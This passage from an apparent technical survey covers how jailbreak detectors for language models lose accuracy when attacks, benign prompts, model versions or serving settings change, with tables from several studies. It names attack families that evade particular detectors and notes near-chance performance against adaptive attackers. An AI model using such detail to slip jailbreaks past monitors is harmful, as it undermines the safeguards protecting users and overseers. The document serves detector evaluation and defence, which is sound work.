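Suppose a detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on A. On B, its balanced accuracy is 0.71 with A's threshold and 0.90 with B's own. The ranking loss is 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03, and the threshold loss is 0.90 − 0.71 = 0.19. They add up to the total drop of 0.22, most of which occurs because A's threshold doesn't suit B.

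Set B needs two parts because a threshold chosen as the best on one set of prompts looks better on those prompts than it really is. Without the split, the threshold loss would look too large and the ranking loss too small. On small sets, sampling error can make either loss slightly negative.

The direction has to stay fixed because a score can rank B's prompts in reverse order, and the operator of a service that receives both kinds of prompt doesn't know which direction to apply to a new one.

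### Why the AUC can stay high

The AUC compares the scores of jailbreak and benign prompts within the same test set. If every score in set B is higher than in set A by the same amount, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC is the same for both sets. But a threshold chosen on set A can still misclassify many prompts in set B.

Suppose high scores are suspicious, and the scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These values reproduce the losses in the example:

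| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean benign score | 0 | 1.7 |
| Mean jailbreak score | 3 | 4.26 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Best threshold | 1.5 | 2.98 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy at 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the detector catches nearly every jailbreak prompt in B but also flags 58% of the benign ones. Reporting only the AUCs of 0.98 and 0.96 would make the detector look almost unaffected by the change of source. Pooling the two sets lowers the AUC to 0.94, because some jailbreak prompts from A are then compared with benign prompts from B, but this small drop gives little indication that the false positive rate on B is 58%.

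The two losses call for different remedies. In each row below, the detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on A:

| B, with A's threshold | B, with its own threshold | Ranking loss | Threshold loss | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Keep the threshold |
| 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.19 | Keep the score and choose a new threshold |
| 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.01 | Retrain the detector or use another score |
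| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Use another score, or a rule with two cut-offs |

The two detectors both score 0.71 in the first column, but a new threshold improves only one of them. The score in the last row ranks the prompts in B in reverse. With the direction fixed, its best threshold flags either every prompt or none, so its result can't exceed 0.50.

A new threshold fully solves the problem only if B's prompts replace A's, or if the service can identify which source each prompt came from. Otherwise, a service that receives both in equal numbers needs a compromise threshold. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 2.25 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on A and 0.84 on B, both lower than they would be if each source had its own threshold.

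### What to change between the two sets

**Leaving out one attack family** means tuning on every kind of attack except one, such as role-play prompts written by another model, and testing on that kind. The benign prompts come from the same source throughout, so the FPR should hardly change and any fall in balanced accuracy should come from missed attacks. The result depends on how attacks are grouped into families. If two attacks that optimise a suffix count as separate families, a detector tuned on one may do well on the other even if it can't detect readable jailbreaks.

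**Leaving out one whole dataset** changes the length, format, topics, attacks and often the labelling rules at once. This test comes closest to meeting a new source in real use, but it doesn't show which change caused a drop in performance. Related datasets, such as Gandalf and Mosscap, have to be left out together.

Many datasets in this field contain only one class. AdvBench has only harmful requests and AlpacaEval only benign ones, so holding out either one for testing gives a TPR or an FPR, but not the balanced accuracy, which needs both. With one-class datasets, a detector can also label prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

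**Changing only the benign set**, say from everyday questions to coding tasks, doesn't affect the TPR at a fixed threshold because the attacks are the same. Any change in the AUC or balanced accuracy therefore comes from the benign prompts.

**Matched prompts** pair each harmful prompt with a benign one on the same topic or in nearly the same words. A detector that has learned only that chemistry is suspicious will give both prompts in a chemistry pair similar scores. For a matched set, the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt has the more suspicious score is worth reporting alongside the usual error rates. Suppose a harmful prompt about computer security scores 0.9 and its benign match scores 0.7, while a harmful prompt about cooking scores 0.5 and its benign match scores 0.2. The detector ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the harmful prompts from the benign ones,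 because the benign security prompt scores higher than the harmful cooking prompt. The best possible balanced accuracy is 0.75.

### Attacks absent from training

Candogan and colleagues trained SPD on different combinations of attacks against Vicuna 13B and tested each version on five kinds. The "adaptive" prompts come from a published collection of attacks that Candogan and colleagues put in the same gradient-based family as GCG. The columns are training attacks, and the cells are the share of test prompts that SPD caught:

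| Test attack | GCG | AutoDAN | GCG and AutoDAN | PAIR | GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 98% | 34% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 99% | 96% | 13% | 2% |
| Adaptive | 71% | 0% | 63% | 46% | 92% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 13% | 83% | 71% |
| PAP | 36% | 3% | 44% | 84% | 68% |

The version trained on GCG caught 98% of GCG prompts but none of the 400 AutoDAN prompts. Testing it on a random split of a GCG collection would not have revealed the failure on AutoDAN.

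Candogan and colleagues conclude that the family of an attack matters more than the specific attack. The results for PAIR and PAP support this, since both attacks use a language model to reword the request, and a detector trained on PAIR alone caught 84% of PAP prompts, though there were only 25 of them. The 3% for PAP in the AutoDAN column is a misprint or belongs in another row, because one prompt in 25 is already 4%. The results for adaptive prompts fit the conclusion less well. A detector trained on GCG caught 71% of them, and adding PAIR, which is from a different family, raised this to 92%. Adding AutoDAN lowered it to 63%.

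The table has no false positive rates, so some of the differences between columns may come from the detector being stricter in some versions than in others. The table also doesn't show whether detection fell because the scores ranked prompts less accurately or because the boundary was in the wrong place. The AutoDAN prompts might have ranked above most benign prompts and still fallen on the benign side of the SVM's fixed boundary.

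The zeros may come from the constant b in the SVM's formula. The other terms shrink as a prompt gets further from the training prompts, so a prompt unlike all of them scores close to b. The detector flags every such prompt if b is positive and allows every one if b is negative. The constant often favours the larger class. SPD's standard Vicuna training set had 590 attacks and 400 benign prompts, and the detector trained on it flagged most unfamiliar coding prompts. With 200 GCG prompts as the only attacks, benign prompts would be the larger class, and the detector trained on that set allowed all the unfamiliar AutoDAN prompts. This explanation is a guess that fits the results, and checking it would require the fitted constants.

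Chen and colleagues report better transfer for FJD, the first-token confidence score. They trained the vector version of its instruction on GCG and AutoDAN prompts and tested it on cipher prompts, which look nothing like either. These are the AUCs against cipher prompts:

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Trained instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.83 | 0.88 |

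Training on other attacks improved the ranking of cipher prompts on Vicuna and Guanaco, but less than that of AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna, the gain was 0.07 for cipher prompts and 0.20 for AutoDAN prompts. This is good evidence of a small ranking loss, but these results involve no threshold, so they don't show how large the threshold loss is.

Their published error rates don't show how a single threshold would perform across attacks, because they apparently come from a different threshold for each attack. One threshold would give roughly equal FPRs on similar benign prompts. But on Vicuna 13B, FJD's FPR is 12% in the AutoDAN test and 31% in the AdvPrompter test, although the benign prompts come from the same collections. Without the added instruction, the two FPRs are 95% and 17%. A service has to pick one threshold before it knows which attack is coming, so its error rates would be worse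 than the published ones, or at least different.

Zhang and colleagues did keep each detector's decision rule the same across six attack sets on Llama 3 8B. SelfGrader also used the same graded examples throughout, and generating those examples afresh five times changed the share of attacks that got through by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The table compares it with WildGuard and with Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for attack prompts. It gives the share of attacks that each let through:

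| Attack set | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GCG | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 42% | 2% | 0% |
| DrAttack (request split into fragments) | 94% | 50% | 0% |
| MultiJail (requests in Bengali) | 100% | 81% | 12% |
| ActorAttack (request spread over several turns) | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mean | 41% | 39% | 3% |

Prompt Guard and WildGuard have nearly the same mean but fail on different attacks. Prompt Guard caught more than nine in ten hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks but missed nearly all of DrAttack and MultiJail, so a team that tested it only on the first two would have overestimated how well it detects the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Prompt Guard overfitted to its training data. A threshold that suits some attacks and not others would produce the same pattern, and the pass rates alone aren't enough to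 determine which explanation is correct.

The perplexity filter in the same test let through 94% of attacks on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a threshold calibrated on external data, which would make it threshold loss. Chen and colleagues' AUCs for perplexity, measured on older models, allow a rough check of that explanation. The AUCs against AutoDAN were high enough for a lower threshold to catch some prompts, though with considerably more false positives. Against hand-written jailbreaks they were only about 0.5 to 0.7, so a new threshold could recover much less, and ranking loss is the more likely explanation there. However, the two papers use different models and different collections of hand-written prompts, so only the filter's scores on Llama 3 would settle the question.

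### Benign prompts from another source

The coding prompts that SPD wrongly flagged are a test in which only the benign set changes. Combining the FPR of 67.6% with SPD's usual TPR of 93.7% gives a balanced accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.91 on the familiar benign sets. Candogan and colleagues tried a second new set, AI2-ARC, which contains multiple-choice reasoning questions. They then added 200 training prompts from each of the new sets and tested again. These are the false positive rates:

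| Test prompts | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-ARC | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CodeXGLUE | 0.2% | 0.15% | 67.6% | 8.6% |

Three of the four combinations had a very low FPR from the start, so a new source isn't always a problem. The coding prompts aren't inherently hard for this type of detector, since the Llama 2 version hardly ever flagged them. The failure on Vicuna would have been difficult to predict without running the test.

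Retraining the detector with 200 more examples removed most of the false positives on Vicuna. Retraining changes how the detector ranks prompts as well as where its boundary lies, so we can't tell from this result whether a new threshold alone would have been enough. The retrained detector's true positive rate also matters, because new benign examples can shift the boundary so that the detector misses some attacks.

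In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect, which is clearly ranking loss. Their scores resemble output-probability scores but are computed from hidden states, the vectors a model passes from one layer to the next. About two thirds of the way through the network, they multiply the hidden state at each prompt token by the matrix the model normally uses to produce its final logits. This gives an early version of the next-token distribution, and they compute its entropy. One of their scores, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which the entropy falls. On Gemma, where harmful prompts show the opposite trend, it is the share of steps at which the entropy rises.

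They used harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and changed only the benign set. The table gives monotonicity's mean AUC over the three harmful sets:

| Benign set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| UltraChat | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

UltraChat contains ordinary assistant conversations, while JailbreakBench's benign prompts are deliberately close to harmful requests. They include a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. On Llama, a StrongREJECT request had a more suspicious score than a JailbreakBench benign prompt in only 9% of pairs. Reversing which scores count as suspicious would correct this comparison but make the ones with UltraChat and WildJailbreak much worse.

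WildJailbreak's benign prompts were even easier to separate than UltraChat's, although the dataset was made to train models against jailbreaks. The name or purpose of a benign set therefore doesn't reliably indicate how easily a particular score will separate its prompts from jailbreaks.

Nikolenko and colleagues interpret the drop as showing what the score measures. They argue that it doesn't imply more false positives in typical use, where most benign prompts are routine. That is fair for a general assistant, but it would do little to reassure anyone running a service for nurses, lawyers or security staff, whose ordinary questions look more like those in JailbreakBench. The study is also limited as a test of jailbreak detection because its harmful prompts are undisguised requests and it didn't check whether the models complied with them.

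### What a detector has learned instead of harm

When a detector fails on a new source, controlled rewrites of the prompts can help identify what it relied on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used this method on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states rather than its output probabilities. Each probe was an SVM that read the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

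Wang and colleagues trained the probes on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. With a random split, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They then tested the probes on three datasets that had played no part in training: Dolly, which is benign, and AdvBench and HarmBench, which are harmful. These are four of the fourteen results:

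| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy, random split | Dolly flagged | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, BeaverTails | 99.6% | 16.0% | 43.4% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5% | 14.0% | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTails | 99.6% | 14.4% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Qwen probe in the first row caught more of AdvBench than any other probe, but its balanced accuracy on Dolly and AdvBench together is only 0.64. The probe in the last row has a balanced accuracy of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, because it flagged a larger share of the benign prompts than of the harmful ones. A lower threshold might help some of these probes. But the prompts that the last probe scored as most suspicious are mostly harmless, so at least part of its failure comes from how it ranks prompts.

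Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned how the training prompts were worded. They first showed that a simple classifier, naive Bayes applied to counts of words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the same random splits. Wording alone is therefore enough to separate the datasets, though the probes could have been using something else.

Rewriting the prompts gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the style of instruction while keeping the meaning. After this change, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 4% of the AdvBench rewrites, down from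 79%, and the probe on Gemma 3 4B flagged 17%, down from 76%.

The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words with harmless meanings, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process.

These results are strong evidence that the probes relied heavily on instruction patterns and trigger words. The paraphrases probably changed length and tone as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate one feature of the wording. It also covers only plain harmful requests and hidden states, so it doesn't show whether scores from output probabilities depend on wording to the same degree. Running a detector such as FJD on the harmless versions and comparing their scores with those of the originals could answer that question.

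### Other explanations for a drop

A fall in balanced accuracy on set B doesn't always mean that the detector has overfitted to set A. The sets may define a jailbreak differently, and this matters most for scores read from the model's reply. Suppose A contains only successful jailbreaks and B contains every attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without a guardrail, only 2% of AutoDAN attempts and 23% of ActorAttack attempts drew a harmful response from Llama 3 8B. If a detector catches 95% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones, its TPR on such an AutoDAN set would be

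0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.117

The TPR has fallen from 95% to about 12%, but the detector still catches the same share of successful attacks. Evaluators can check for this by running B's prompts on the protected model and reporting the TPR separately for successful and failed attacks.

This can't explain why SPD missed every AutoDAN prompt, because Candogan and colleagues had discarded the attacks that failed. It can't explain the perplexity filter's misses either, since perplexity doesn't depend on the reply.

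Labels can also differ for benign prompts. One of JailbreakBench's benign prompts asks for an email that gets a user to give their login credentials, and Nikolenko and colleagues describe its intent as close to phishing. A detector that flags it may be applying a stricter policy than the dataset's. Relabeling a sample of B by hand under A's rules would show how many apparent errors are disagreements of this kind. Such disagreements are unlikely to explain most of Wang and colleagues' false positives on rewritten prompts, because the paraphrases kept the same content and the probes allowed most of them.

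Set B may also simply be harder. Its prompts may overlap so much with benign ones that even a detector trained on B does badly. The way to find out is to train a version on B and test it on held-out prompts from B. SPD's results on Vicuna allow this comparison:

| Test attack | Trained on GCG | Trained on the test attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 98% |
| PAIR | 5% | 83% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 99% |

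PAIR prompts are somewhat harder to detect than GCG prompts, since SPD caught only 83% of them even when trained on PAIR prompts. If the versions of SPD had similar false positive rates, this difficulty accounts for 15 of the 93 percentage points between the GCG-trained version's detection rates on GCG and PAIR prompts, and the change of attack accounts for the other 78. AutoDAN prompts were no harder to detect than GCG prompts once SPD was trained on some, so difficulty doesn't explain why the GCG-trained version caught no AutoDAN prompts.

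## Recalibrating when the model or its traffic changes

A threshold can stop working even if users keep sending the same prompts, because scores also depend on the model version, the input format, and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these can shift every score. Traffic also changes, usually more slowly.

### Changes that move the scores

A new model version gives different logits for the same prompt. In the worst case, even the direction of the score changes, as it does for first-token confidence on AutoDAN prompts between Llama 2 and Vicuna. Chen and colleagues list this variation between versions among the limits of FJD, their first-token detector. Versions respond differently to the same wording, so the instruction that FJD adds changes confidence by a different amount on each.

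The chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If a software update drops the line break that normally ends this text, the model may give a line break a probability close to 1 as the first token of its reply to every prompt, jailbreak or benign. A detector that looks for low first-token confidence would then flag nothing. The replies would still look normal, because the model would write the missing line break itself.

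FJD's added sentence is effectively a system prompt, the set of instructions a service puts before every conversation. It reversed the ranking of AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 13B. A service that rewrites its own system prompt, perhaps to make the replies friendlier, could shift the scores just as much without noticing. The position of an instruction can matter too. When Chen and colleagues put FJD's instruction after the user's prompt instead of before it on Llama 2 7B, most wordings worked about as well but a few did worse. They measured this by AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank prompts, so the best threshold may have moved even where AUC stayed about the same.

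The effect of temperature is easy to calculate. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 12, 10, 9 and 5, and a detector that flags a prompt when its highest probability is below 0.75:

| Temperature | Highest probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | Allow |
| 1 | 0.843 | Allow |
| 1.5 | 0.710 | Flag |
| 2 | 0.617 | Flag |

The decision changes at a temperature of about 1.33, even though the prompt and the model stay the same. Raising the temperature lowers the highest probability for every prompt unless all the logits are equal, so a fixed threshold flags more prompts, both benign and jailbreak.

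Services use temperature to control how varied replies are. If the detector reads probabilities after the software has applied that setting, raising the temperature to make replies more varied also unintentionally makes the detector stricter. Reading the logits before the setting is applied, and using a separate, fixed temperature for the detector, avoids this problem.

### What a commercial interface returns

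A service that uses someone else's model through an interface may not receive the logits. If it receives only the few highest probabilities, it can't compute the score at a different temperature, because softmax needs the whole vocabulary. Suppose the interface returns only the two highest probabilities from the example, 0.843 and 0.114, at a temperature of 1. If the detector rescales them to a temperature of 2 and normalizes them to add up to 1, it gets a score of 0.731 instead of the correct 0.617. A detector that flags scores below 0.70 would then allow a prompt that it should flag. The error can be larger with a real vocabulary, because tens of thousands of tokens are missing from the calculation.

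Some scores don't need the full next-token distribution, as entropy does. The highest probability at the interface's own temperature requires only one number. SPD can work with five probabilities per position, though it caught fewer jailbreaks on Vicuna with only five.

The published tests on commercial models are old. Chen and colleagues ran FJD on ChatGPT-3.5, whose interface returned the probabilities of the tokens it generated. Against attacks that were built on three open-weight models and also worked on ChatGPT, FJD's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96. In the same kind of test on Llama 3 8B, it was 0.88 to 0.94. SPD's tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Interfaces to current models may return different information, and a provider can change or withdraw access to probabilities. Anyone planning such a detector has to check the exact model's documentation to see whether the interface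 returns probabilities, how many it returns, and whether they already reflect the temperature setting.

A first-token score may also fail on models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning may begin in much the same way whatever the user asked. FJD's and SPD's tests used only models that answer directly, so they don't show whether such a score works on reasoning models. The closest evidence is SENTRY's clear separation on a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, but SENTRY reads ten tokens and that test used only one disguise.

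If an interface hides the reasoning, the detector can only use token probabilities from the start of the final answer. By then the model has already done most of the computation. The reasoning may also have determined whether the model will answer or refuse, so the next-token distribution could be concentrated in either case.

### The same rule on different models

The same rule usually gives different thresholds for different models. When Liang and colleagues set LoD to flag a tenth of the safe MOAT questions, the thresholds were 0.075 for LLaVA, 0.071 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.041 for CogVLM. LoD's score sums squared error over the layers it uses, so some of this variation could come from using more layers in one model than in another.

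LLaVA's threshold of 0.075 would work almost unchanged on Qwen2.5-VL, but not on CogVLM. The highest score among the safe questions on CogVLM was 0.057, so LLaVA's threshold would flag none of them instead of a tenth. It would also miss at least one attack that CogVLM's own threshold catches, because the lowest-scoring JOOD attack prompt scored 0.059.

Azov and colleagues measured how much performance a new threshold recovers. Their detector, SALLIE, uses hidden states rather than output probabilities. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the stored training inputs whose hidden states are most similar to those of the new input, and computes the share that are malicious. The score is the average of these shares. Besides the threshold, its settings are the number of stored inputs to retrieve, the range of layers and how much to compress the hidden states.

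They compared three ways of making these choices. With shared settings, every model used the same values. With threshold-only recalibration, each model kept the shared values but got its own threshold. Full recalibration chose everything separately for each model. Text and images had separate settings throughout, and the stored hidden states always came from the model in use. These are the balanced accuracies over text and images together:

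| Model | Shared settings | New threshold only | Full recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79–0.80 | 0.828 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.73–0.74 | 0.887 | not tested |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 0.73–0.74 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | at most 0.71 | 0.598 | 0.675 |

Azov and colleagues report balanced accuracy only for full recalibration, so the middle column is calculated from their error counts. For the shared settings they report only F1. On the first three models, that is enough to calculate a narrow range for balanced accuracy, because the shared thresholds were higher than the models' own thresholds on the same scores and so can't have produced more false positives. On SmolVLM2 the shared thresholds were lower, so F1 gives only an upper limit on balanced accuracy.

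Gemma 4 is the best stand-in for a model upgrade, because Azov and colleagues chose the shared settings using only Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5. At the shared threshold of 0.90, SALLIE detected about half of the attack images on Gemma 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.61 raised this to 96%, with three false positives among 460 benign images. The score still ranked the images well, and nearly all of the missed attacks were due to the old threshold.

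Recalibrating more settings didn't always help. On Phi-3.5, changing only the threshold caught 630 of the 646 attack images and flagged none of the 460 benign ones. Full recalibration caught all 646 attack images but also flagged 49 benign ones. It searched 175 combinations of settings using a validation set with only 1,000 benign images, all from one source. The chosen combination met the limit of one false positive per 1,000 on those images but flagged 37% of the benign inputs from another source, LLaVA-Bench.

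On SmolVLM2, no threshold for text met the limit, even on the validation set, and full recalibration helped only a little. Azov and colleagues suggest that differences in safety training may explain SmolVLM2's poor results, but the models also differ in size, design and training data. Their results come from small vision-language models, and recalibration might help more or less with scores based on output probabilities.

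### How a detector ages

Attacks and ordinary requests also change while the model stays the same. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset to measure this, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts are real messages from WildChat, a public record of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

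The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. They drew ten a day, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added a different harmful request to each. The dates of most jailbreaks are therefore estimates of when people might have used them. A template can appear in the first month and again much later, which makes the later months easier for a detector trained on the first.

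Piet and colleagues' detector is a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B, so it doesn't use the kind of score discussed in most of the earlier sections. When they trained it on the first month's prompts and didn't update it, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. They compared it with two versions that they retrained every week, one using labels that people gave to all the new prompts and the other using labels from the previous week's classifier.

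| Training | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that Piet and colleagues never retrained caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, while the one retrained on its own labels caught 99.7%. A looser threshold could close only part of this gap. Over the whole period, allowing ten times as many false positives cut the old detector's misses from 4.2% to 2.0%, while retraining cut them to 0.3% without adding false positives.

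Surprisingly, human labels made no difference, provided the detector started with enough labelled data. With only one week of initial labelled data, the detector trained on its own labels caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, while one that was never retrained caught 98.0%. The retrained detector did worse because its early mistakes had become training data.

Retraining the detector on its own labels also did little against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which were absent from the collection. Among the prompts that drew a harmful response, it caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts. Their slower monitor, which puts other harmful requests into a suspicious prompt and checks whether a model answers them, caught 79% and 51% respectively. A jailbreak that the detector labels benign goes into the next training set as a benign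 example, so weekly retraining could even make the detector keep missing a new attack.

The rates in the table also assume that the service can find the threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1%. Each retrained classifier needs its own threshold because its scores differ. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% takes at least 999 benign prompts, but the collection has only about 450 per week. A service with about 450 benign prompts per week that replaces its classifier weekly would need more than two weeks of benign prompts to set each threshold.

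### A recalibration routine

A service can handle both kinds of change with the same routine:

1. Log the score and decision for every prompt, along with the versions of the model, template, system prompt and detector settings.
2. Compare the scores of recent benign prompts with those of the benign prompts in the tuning set. Do this regularly, and before any update goes live.
3. If they differ, reset the threshold using fresh benign prompts.
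4. Score recent attacks at the new threshold and measure the TPR for each type.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is suitable for the second step. With 1,000 prompts in each set, chance produces a distance above about 0.06 only one time in 20. Counting how many recent benign prompts the old threshold flags is also useful, because a change near the threshold matters much more than one in the middle of the distribution. If the target FPR is 1%, 2,000 benign prompts should produce about 20 flags, and chance variation will usually keep the count between 11 and 29.

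When the scores have moved, rerunning the old tuning prompts on the current system helps find the reason. Their text hasn't changed, so any change in their scores must come from the model, the format or the software. If their scores are the same as before, the traffic has changed.

The benign sample for the third step must include benign prompts that the detector flagged. Suppose the service instead discards all flagged prompts, treats the rest as benign, and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. Their scores are all on the safe side of the old threshold, so the new threshold is stricter. On unchanged traffic, the FPR would rise from 1% to about 2% after one reset and to nearly 10% after nine. Having people check a sample of the flagged prompts prevents this, because the service can then add the benign ones back to the benign sample with the right weight.

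Resetting the threshold on benign prompts restores the FPR because the FPR depends only on benign scores. The TPR depends on the scores of jailbreak prompts, which may have moved differently. Suppose high scores are suspicious and the scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The benign mean is 0, the jailbreak mean is 3, and a threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 91%. An update then raises the benign mean to 1. The service moves the threshold to 2.645 and the FPR returns to 5%, but the TPR could be any of these:

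| Jailbreak mean after the update | TPR at the new threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 | 91% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |

The benign scores are identical in all three rows, so no number of benign prompts could tell the service which row it is in.

For threshold-only recalibration in SALLIE, Azov and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that met their false positive limit, so the threshold depended only on benign scores. On images, the false positive rate was below 1% on both Gemma 4 and SmolVLM2, but the detector caught 96% of the attack images on Gemma 4 and 23% on SmolVLM2.

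If the detector is meant to catch only successful jailbreaks, the attacks for the fourth step need new labels after a model update, because the new version may refuse prompts that worked on the old one.

A single TPR for all recent attacks can also hide complete failure on one group of them. After full recalibration on Gemma 3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image-based prompt injections from the VPI-Bench collection but none of the 140 from Astra. If no threshold restores the TPR at a tolerable FPR, the score no longer ranks enough attacks above benign prompts, and the detector needs retraining or a different score.

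Even a recent set of attacks may contain none designed to evade this particular detector. Chen and colleagues found that FJD performed near chance against attackers with full knowledge of the model and the detector, so good performance on a fixed prompt set does not guarantee good performance against attackers who adapt.
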